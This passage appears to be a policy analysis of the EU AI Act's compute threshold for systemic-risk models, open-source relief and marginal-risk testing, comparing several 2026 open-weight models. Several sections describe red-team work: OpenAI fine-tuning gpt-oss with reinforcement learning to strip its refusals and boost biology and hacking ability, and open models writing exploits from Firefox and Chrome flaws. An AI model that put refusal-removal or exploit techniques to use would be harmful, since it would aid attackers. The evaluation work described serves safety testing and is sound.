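By a rough count, four original open-weight models from before 2026 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and companies made all of them. The formula is enough to put Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B above that level. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok-2 took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 about 2 × 10^25, but neither developer has disclosed enough to confirm this. The count may miss others, and it excludes the large open models of 2026, for most of which outsiders have only estimates. Most well-known open models from before 2026, including DeepSeek's, were below the threshold.

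Models that universities and non-profits trained from scratch are lower still:

| Model | Made by | Parameters × tokens | Training compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | EleutherAI | 12 billion × 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion × 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion × 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
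| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |

Apertus would have crossed the threshold with about 24 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion, and a successor twice its size would cross it on the same data. Apertus could also cross it gradually, because any training its makers add after publication counts towards the total.

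The cost of a training run at the threshold gives some idea of who the limit might affect. With the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumes in one of its examples, 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6 million H100-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that costs about $11 million to $17 million. At 40% utilisation, which is closer to what Meta achieved, it costs $14 million to $21 million. These estimates cover only the final run and exclude staff, data and failed experiments. At $2 an hour, the chip time for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million.

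A company that can spend $15 million on chips can probably afford to test the resulting model. But a university often receives time on a public supercomputer, as BigScience did for BLOOM, and it can't use that time to pay people who know how to test for help with bioweapons. A public project could therefore reach the threshold without a budget of that size. This problem will grow if computing keeps getting cheaper and the threshold stays the same.

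Some of the duties are also hard to meet in open science. A provider must keep mitigating systemic risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, but a laboratory cannot monitor or change the copies people have downloaded. That is a good reason to test the model carefully before publication, which the laboratory can do.

The compute threshold is less of an obstacle to research that builds on an existing large model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released Tülu 3 405B, its own fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's training run had already put the model above the threshold. But under the Commission's one-third rule, the institute would have taken on a provider's duties only if it had added more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and fine-tuning normally takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act's exemption for purely scientific research also has no upper limit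 on compute.

The threshold currently burdens little open science, but the most ambitious public project is close to it. A laboratory that wants to train the next Apertus has a reason to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP even if a better model would be harmless. It is hard to know whether any laboratory has done so, because a developer can always give other reasons for a model's size.

### What can correct a wrong result?

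A provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk must do so when it notifies the European Commission, and must supply the evidence. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the number of training examples and how the provider selected and processed its data. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

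The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. Because those improve, the provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a much better argument in late 2026 than it would have had in 2023. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so the argument is harder to make at 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Safeguards do not help, because the Commission still counts abilities that they block.

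The procedure could exempt a large but mediocre academic model from the systemic-risk duties. However, the provider has to comply with those duties while the Commission decides, and the guidelines' description of the procedure gives no deadline for a decision. Much of the recommended evidence would also appear in the technical documentation under Annex XI, so a laboratory would have to write down much of the information that the relief was supposed to spare it from documenting. If its request succeeds, the duties cease to apply on the day it is notified, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

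A model that was among the best when its provider notified the Commission may be worse than dozens of others two years later. The guidelines describe a later reassessment only for models that the Commission itself has designated, so a model that entered the class through the presumption may have to stay in it until the threshold changes.

A compute threshold can also miss models that should be covered, so the Commission can designate models below it. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark performance and the number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that the Commission was relying on such alerts to investigate possible violations before its enforcement powers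 took effect.

Designation could cover DeepSeek-V3 despite its low compute, because its 671 billion parameters and good benchmark results count towards designation. But designation works less well in practice for open-weight models, because one of the Annex XIII criteria relies on registered users. It presumes a high impact on the market when a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. People can download an open model without registering, so a model that 10,000 firms use may have no registered users.

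Timing is a bigger problem. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and officials will usually notice an unexpectedly strong open model only after its release. Designation can still require the provider to evaluate the model and report incidents, but by then copies are in circulation. Designation is therefore a poor way to make sure that a model is tested before publication, though it is a reasonable way to end a provider's documentation relief. A provider that disagrees with the decision can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

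### The 2026 review of the threshold

The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which is EU legislation that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by a law. The Parliament or the Council can block the act, normally within three months, but they do not have to negotiate its text. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

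Those two reasons can support opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which suggests lowering it. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold covers models that are no longer unusual, which suggests raising it. If the class is meant for the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities implies, the threshold should rise as those models advance. If it is meant for models that can do a particular kind of harm, the threshold should fall as reaching that ability takes less compute.

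Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and including a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted it to be stronger or easier to use. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider simplification of digital rules.

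*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for the threshold to be raised to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that the present figure may be too blunt and cover less capable models than lawmakers intended. That is a fair description of the lower end of the class. But if training efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would match one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023. The new threshold would be ten times higher in raw compute, but 270 times higher in 2023-equivalent compute, which is a crude measure of ability.

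The review appeared to be progressing in February 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note, seen by MLex, that listed the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models were first on the list. The Commission had 'de-prioritised' work on the criteria for systemic risk, among other items, though it was unclear whether that ruled out adopting them in 2026.

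Two months later there was still no commitment. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. He described a tension between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. Developers need predictability because they plan large training runs well in advance and need to know which duties will apply when a run ends.

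The Digital Omnibus left the compute threshold unchanged in July, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since. The Commission has therefore begun enforcing a threshold designed around the best models of 2023.

The order of work in the February note also creates a risk. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP first, models between the old threshold and the new one would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Those with a qualifying licence would gain the documentation relief, which would probably do little harm. But they would also escape the safety duties unless the Commission designated them one by one, and it would have postponed work on the criteria it needs to do that.

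## Could relief depend on marginal risk?

A marginal-risk rule would take account of what other developers have already published, which neither a licence nor a compute figure reflects. Researchers have developed a way to estimate added risk and have published some measurements since 2025, but none were made to decide which developers should write documents for the AI Office.

### A method in six steps

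In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps, adapted from threat analysis in computer security, for judging what open models add to a particular kind of misuse. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for organisations that publish, host or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative.

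One of their own examples is the use of a model to search software automatically for flaws.

| Step | Question | Their answer for automated flaw-finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might misuse a model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious is the problem without open models? | Attackers need only one flaw, and have long had free tools that help find it |
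| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Layers of security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| 4. Added risk | What evidence is there that open models make things worse? | No known case of an attacker succeeding this way; hosts of closed models would also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers |
| 5. Ease of defence | How well can defenders adapt? | Fairly well, since they can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
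| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep getting the best tools and use them, and better models do not upset the balance |

They concluded that open models added little risk of this kind at the time. In their other worked example, faked sexual images of real people, they concluded that open models added substantial risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models run on a laptop or phone, and there were already victims. The method therefore doesn't always support release.

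Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to check seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. A study might show, for instance, that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, but not check whether the same information is on the web. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but doesn't by itself show that open models increase the risk. This was the state of the evidence in February 2024, when Llama 2 was one of the leading open models.

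The answer in the table is dated, and an official who filled in step 4 correctly in 2024 would need to fill it in again. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, which gives an attacker time to try to work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing the organisation's research, summarises an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. In researchers' tests, GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, producing working attacks for about $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by shipping updates faster.

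The method also leaves out two things that a rule on relief would need. As its authors acknowledge, it doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk, so it can't determine how much risk is too much. It also doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

The most thorough published test of a single release is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in computer security. The company also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Only this second question is about marginal risk. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives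 novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, whatever other developers have released, so the first question is about absolute risk.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. The researchers assumed the attacker had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

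In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's best hosted models, on one of the company's tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, a leading open model, with web browsing. The version altered for hacking barely improved. On simulated networks, none of the models, including o3, completed an attack without hints.

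OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models, and released the model. The evidence for that conclusion is fairly good, because few attackers have better training tools than OpenAI. The researchers didn't give rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the conclusion that it adds little at most. But they used small training sets and simple software tools, so they may have missed some of gpt-oss's abilities. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the testing.

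The study's baseline also went out of date. Two other open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after the SecureBio tests had finished, so those tests don't compare gpt-oss with them.

### Do models help novices in a real laboratory?

A model can score well on biology questions without being much use in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without written protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

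The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to use the internet without AI. The others could also use the leading hosted models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

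The trial could still have missed a large benefit from AI, because there were only nine successes in total. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

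The models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which may explain why the effect was modest. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but the trial can't show how much difference that would make.

Hong and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, for the concern that AI could help people misuse biology. They also cite its observation that researchers have done little to find out whether good test scores translate into practical help in a laboratory. The trial partly fills that gap, but only for hosted models.

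### How long before open models catch up?

Evidence about hosted models becomes relevant to open ones within months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones in computer security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models with closed models whose release dates are known. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

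AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But it treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI warns that the figures don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were unusually large advances.

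Epoch AI tracks the delay for general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. For computer security, its October 2026 figure was six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations' data and gives a lag of four to eight months for general ability. These estimates use different tests, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is still closing.

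The lag between open and closed models compares open models with the closed frontier rather than with what an attacker already has, so it doesn't measure marginal risk. It does help in interpreting the laboratory trial. In April 2026 Moonshot AI published the open model Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released in the last weeks of the trial, scores 150.0, and the older hosted models from that summer score lower. An open model with roughly the same general ability as those in the trial was therefore available within a year, though it may not be as good at biology.

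### The answer depends on the baseline

"What people can already do" could mean several things, and the choice can change the result. The table compares the biological risk from gpt-oss at its release with four baselines.

| Compared with | Evidence | Apparent added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Web search without AI | The laboratory trial, which used hosted models of the same period | Probably modest, though the trial can't rule out a doubling of success |
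| o3 without its refusals | Altered gpt-oss does worse on most of OpenAI's tests | Little or none |
| o3 as customers get it | No direct comparison | Could be considerable if o3's safeguards work |
| Best open models of mid-2025 | Altered gpt-oss leads on some tests, often narrowly | Small |

The second and third rows differ because of an assumption about safeguards. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests to represent what a skilled attacker could get by tricking the normal version. That is a reasonable upper limit for a skilled attacker but a poor guide to what a novice could get. In one test of planning a biological attack, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts. If o3's refusals stop most people as effectively as gpt-oss's did in that test, the ability to remove refusals is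 a large part of the risk an open release adds.

Public institutes have run into the same difficulty. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with a test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, the best existing open model, scored 24%. The leading American models, which are closed, averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3's score was therefore a third higher than GLM-5.2's but less than half the closed models' average. However, the institutes tested the closed models with safeguards turned off, and the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so a comparison with the closed models as sold might look quite different.

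A lower price can also add risk when ability stays the same. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost per task of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, the closed model it resembled. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts may care more about that difference than about a few points on a benchmark.

For a decision about one release, the best existing open model is the most sensible baseline, because an attacker who wants weights without safeguards would choose it. A comparison with web search measures how much risk AI adds as a whole, and could deny relief to a weak model for abilities that dozens of others share. A comparison with hosted models is useful only if the regulator knows how well their safeguards work. The drawback of using the best existing open model is that it changes every few months.

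### How small steps add up

Suppose ten developers each publish a model that adds 5% to the risk from the one before. A rule that allows up to 10% per release would approve all of them. The total grows by compounding:

**1.05^10 ≈ 1.63, an increase of 63%**

An alternative is to compare every release with the same starting point and set a ceiling, here 25%.

| Release | Added to the previous model | Added to the starting point | 10% limit per step | 25% fixed ceiling |
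|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% | Relief | Relief |
| 4th | 5% | 22% | Relief | Relief |
| 5th | 5% | 28% | Relief | No relief |
| 10th | 5% | 63% | Relief | No relief |

Nobody can measure risk this precisely, but Wallace and colleagues cautioned that a series of open releases could push models' abilities to dangerous levels in this way, without any single large step. They therefore recommended looking at absolute as well as marginal risk.

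Something like it has already happened to general ability. These five open models are from Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Released | Index score | Margin of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
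| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model's margin of error overlaps heavily with the next one's, so a cautious official could have said at every step that there was no clear difference. But the margins of the first and last models don't overlap. Scores rose by more than 9 points over eleven months, compared with the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, not danger, but tests of dangerous abilities also have wide margins of error, so the same thing could easily happen with them.

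A fixed baseline would stop this drift, but it would be somewhat unfair. In the example, the fifth developer would lose relief for a step no bigger than the four before it. By the tenth release, refusing relief would also do little to reduce the risk, because nine similar models would already be in circulation and nobody could recall them. Officials would have to choose a starting date, and every developer would have a reason to lobby for a later one.

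The starting point would become harder to reconstruct every year. Someone would have to estimate what people could do today if no new model had appeared since, say, August 2025, even though defences, software and people's skills would also have changed. Hong and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem when they needed a group without AI. They blocked AI on the study's laptops and network, but four people in that group still reported using it occasionally to help with the study.

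A moving baseline also creates odd incentives, because a developer who publishes a much more dangerous model than anyone else fails the test, but the next developer to match it passes. One reckless release, possibly by a company that doesn't care about EU relief, would lower the standard for every later developer.

### Could the AI Office run the test?

Someone would have to estimate a model's marginal risk, and each candidate has a weakness. Providers know their models best and can test them earliest, but they want a favourable result. Outside evaluators are more independent, but few have experience of this work. Public institutes can keep their tests secret, which makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, and they have shown that they can compare a new release with existing models. CAISI, for instance, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model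 in computer security when it was released. That is close to the finding a marginal-risk rule would need, but it is uncertain and covers only one field.

Timing is also a problem, because a provider needs to know before release whether it must have its documents ready. Kimi K3 gives some idea of what officials could do by then.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerns a model that Moonshot AI offered as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish by 27 July. According to TechInformed, the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the company hosted the model, and their overall estimate relied on a single benchmark. The eleven days between hosting and planned publication were enough for a preliminary view of one kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds, and their method handles one at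 a time.

When the evidence is uncertain, the result would often depend on whether the provider or the AI Office has the burden of proof. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a provider had to show that its model less than doubles a novice's chance of success, it would fail because the range extends above 2. If the AI Office had to show that the model helps at all, it would also fail because the range extends below 1.

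Making providers prove that their models add little risk would probably hurt small developers most, since they can't afford a study like OpenAI's. Making the AI Office prove the opposite would give relief to almost everyone, including developers whose models nobody had examined. A middle course would be to presume that a model adds little risk if it scores no higher than an existing open model on a published set of tests. The computing for such tests can be cheap. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. But the testers would have to remove the model's refusals first, because otherwise a model could score zero by refusing and look harmless.

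The workload would still be heavy. Epoch AI's data include at least six notable open-weight models released between December 2025 and April 2026, more than one a month, and many smaller models would also need a decision. Each release might change the baseline for the next. Even OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to give every comparison model the same hostile training as its own. Laboratory trials take too long to serve as a routine check. The trial by Hong and colleagues involved almost 24,000 hours of scheduled laboratory time. Its results appeared six months after it ended, by which time newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

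The Commission can evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to help. But so far it has sent safety questions to only about ten companies, whereas a marginal-risk rule would require a judgement on every provider that wants relief, even those whose models are plainly weak. This would also be a strange use of scarce testers, because for many models, credibly estimating the added risk would take more work than the paperwork that relief spares the provider. That effort is easier to justify when deciding who must take safety precautions.

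### What the Act and the Code of Practice compare

The Act's present capability test is simpler than a marginal-risk test because it compares a model with the most advanced models and needs no estimate of what people could do without the release. But the two tests can give different results. Kimi K3 fell well short of the most advanced models at writing exploits, yet it set a record for open-weight models on the same evaluation. Judged on that evaluation alone, and ignoring the presumption based on compute, it would not stand out under the Act's test, even though it was a clear advance on the best existing open model.

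The Act's test is stricter than a marginal-risk test for a model that only matches a frontier model people can already download. That makes sense for safety duties, because each provider can still report incidents and improve its next model, but less sense for identifying the releases that change what an attacker can do.

The EU's code of practice comes closer in form, since it lets providers compare a new model with a particular existing one. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) is for providers of systemic-risk models. Those providers have already lost open-source relief, and the comparison can lighten some of their commitments but can't restore that relief. A provider that shows its model to be "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code doesn't need independent evaluators, according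 to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that providers needn't publish summaries of their safety frameworks and reports for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

The code's test for whether a model is "similarly safe" differs from a marginal-risk test in its reference model. The code requires a reference model that has been through its own process, whereas a marginal-risk test would use whatever attackers can already get, safe or not. Suppose a developer outside the EU publishes a dangerous model that nobody has assessed, and a European company then releases an equally dangerous one. The second release could pass a marginal-risk test because it adds little risk. But that comparison couldn't qualify it as similarly safe, because the first model never complied with the code. The code therefore avoids rewarding developers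 for following a reckless release.

Providers show that two models are similar through comparable benchmark scores and other shared characteristics, such as architecture. Benchmark scores and architecture alone could mislead officials about an open release, because publishing a hosted model's weights lets people run it without the developer's filters but changes neither its scores nor its architecture. The AI Office would need to treat the method of release as one of the characteristics to compare.

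According to the encyclopaedia article, providers usually have this kind of information only about their own models. In practice, that favours large companies that have already taken one model through the whole process. Open weights could help others catch up. If one open model had been through a full assessment, any developer could download it and run the same tests on it and their own model.

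## What would each test decide for the same models, and can the tests be combined?

Five open-weight releases from 2026 show how the three tests work on real models. They come from Mistral AI, Meta, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The university's release, K2-Horizon, is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. It is a family of six models, and the table covers the largest.

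The compute figures use the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter for each training token. The marginal-risk results compare each model with the best open models that already existed. They rely on general benchmarks and computer-security tests because there is little independent evidence on biology.

| | Mistral Large 4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open | K2-Horizon |
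|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Modified MIT; hosting for others needs a separate licence | MIT | Unknown | Larger firms need a separate licence to host it for others | Apache 2.0 |
| Parameters, total / used per token | 1.05 trillion / 49–52 billion | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 816 billion / 42 billion | 379 billion / 24 billion |
| Training tokens | Unknown | 33 trillion | Unknown | Unknown | 17 trillion |
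| Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | 32–34 trillion | 34 trillion | 16 trillion | 40 trillion | 71 trillion |
| Training compute | Roughly 1–2 × 10^25, from hardware | 9.7 × 10^24 before later training | Probably above 10^25 | Unknown | 2.4 × 10^24 before later training |
| Best evidence of ability or added risk | Leads on one security test, trails another open model on two | General score well below the best open models | Wrote a third more working exploits than the best earlier open model | Meta's own claims | Its developers' own tests |
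| **Licence rule** | No relief | Relief | Unknown | No relief | Relief |
| **Compute rule** | Probably no relief | Too close to call | Probably no relief | Unknown | Relief |
| **Marginal-risk rule** | Probably relief | Probably relief | Probably no relief | Unknown | Unknown |
| **The Act today** | No relief | Too close to call | Probably no relief | No relief | Relief |

### How much compute did Mistral Large 4 take?

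Mistral Large 4 uses about 49 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion training tokens:

**10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion**

Nobody outside Mistral can complete the calculation, because the company has not published the number of training tokens. The parameter count is also slightly uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives a range of 49 to 52 billion, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* puts the model card's figure at about 52 billion. If Mistral had used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, its model would be just below the threshold at 49 billion parameters and just above it at 52 billion.

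The compute used to train Mistral Large 4 can also be estimated from the hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months. That comes to about 5.5 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 20% of that speed, the total would be just under 10^25 FLOP, and at 40% about 2 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar design, ran at about a third of its chips' peak speed by the same arithmetic. At that rate, Mistral Large 4 would have taken about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

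That may be too high. It would correspond to 55 trillion tokens, far more than DeepSeek used, so some of the two months may have gone on less efficient work. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time generating attempts at a problem, which they do less efficiently than processing training text. On the other hand, Mistral was still training the model when it offered a preview on 6 October. The total is more likely above the threshold than below it, but the evidence doesn't justify much confidence.

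The Mistral model's licence rules out documentation relief because it requires a separate licence for hosting, which is on the Commission's list of disqualifying terms. The missing training compute figure doesn't change that, but it matters for the safety duties, which apply only above the systemic-risk threshold. Mistral's documents don't show how the company classifies the model, according to news.at.

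Mistral had used Apache 2.0 for its previous model, Mistral Large 3. If it believes the new model is above the compute threshold, it gave up no relief by restricting hosting, because a free licence would not have brought any. If it believes the model is below the threshold, it apparently cared more about hosting revenue than about avoiding the paperwork. The first possibility is a problem for the Act, because the threshold would remove one reason to release the largest models under a free licence.

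### DeepSeek V4 Pro is almost exactly at the threshold

DeepSeek published both of the numbers that the rule of thumb needs. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

**6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP**

This estimate is 3% below the threshold, but it covers only pre-training, the main stage, where a model learns to predict text, and the Commission also counts later training. For DeepSeek's R1, later training added about 5% to the chip time used for the model it was built on. A similar addition would put V4 Pro over the threshold. The rule of thumb also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a text. This grows with the length of the text, and DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens. The true total is therefore probably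 a little above 10^25, though only DeepSeek can confirm it.

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, both the preview and the August version have an MIT licence, which clearly qualifies. The result under the Act then depends on a difference of a few percent in training compute. DeepSeek would get full relief and have no safety duties just below the compute threshold, but would lose the relief and have those duties just above it. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% in a provider's estimate, which is ten times that difference.

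### Where the tests disagree

**Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro** are similar in most respects relevant to risk. They use about the same number of parameters per token and may have taken similar amounts of compute to train. They score 38 and 36 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm. The licence rule separates them because it depends on what users may legally do with each model. A French cloud company can sell access to DeepSeek's model without asking anyone, but it needs Mistral's permission to sell access to Mistral's. The compute and marginal-risk rules would not separate the models on this ground, because an attacker who runs either one privately doesn't need hosting rights.

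The compute rule and the marginal-risk rule would probably give different results for Mistral Large 4 as well. Tom's Hardware, citing Artificial Analysis, reports that the model scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, an end-to-end test of security work. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had already scored 79%. On Artificial Analysis's two other security tests, Mistral's model scored 51% and 16%, against 63% and 26% for MiMo. Someone who already had MiMo would probably gain little from Mistral's release, however much compute went into it. However, these scores are for the preview, and Mistral trained the model for about three more weeks afterwards.

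The K2-Horizon family allows a cleaner comparison of compute and ability, because one laboratory trained several models on the same data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report by the university's K2 Team, compares a dense model that uses 32 billion parameters per token with a mixture-of-experts model that uses fewer than 5 billion. Both trained on 22 trillion tokens, which works out at about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the dense model and 6 × 10^23 for the other. With about a seventh of the compute, the mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model or stayed within a few points of it on every benchmark. The dense model also took more compute than the family's flagship. The K2 Team ran the comparison itself, but it had little reason to favour one of its own models over another.

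Design may also explain the compute rule's oddest result, which is that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would give relief to GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but might deny it to Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are no more capable. GLM-5.3-Flash uses only 18 billion parameters per token and would need about 93 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so it falls below unless Z.ai used an enormous amount of compute for reinforcement learning. It scores 42 on the Intelligence Index, above both other models, and its overall security score of 50 equals Mistral Large 4's. At least for open-weight models, this weakens the argument that a compute threshold still catches the leading models even if it misses some others.

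Kimi K3 would probably not qualify for relief under either the compute rule or the marginal-risk rule, but for unrelated reasons. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its training passes the compute threshold after only 16 trillion tokens, fewer than either DeepSeek or the K2 Team used for their largest models. It would probably fail the marginal-risk rule because it clearly beat the best earlier open model on the British and American institutes' exploit-writing test. The two rules may not keep giving the same result, because Xiaomi and Z.ai have since published open models that score slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the general index. If Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 in November instead of July, the added risk might have looked small, while the compute would have been the same.

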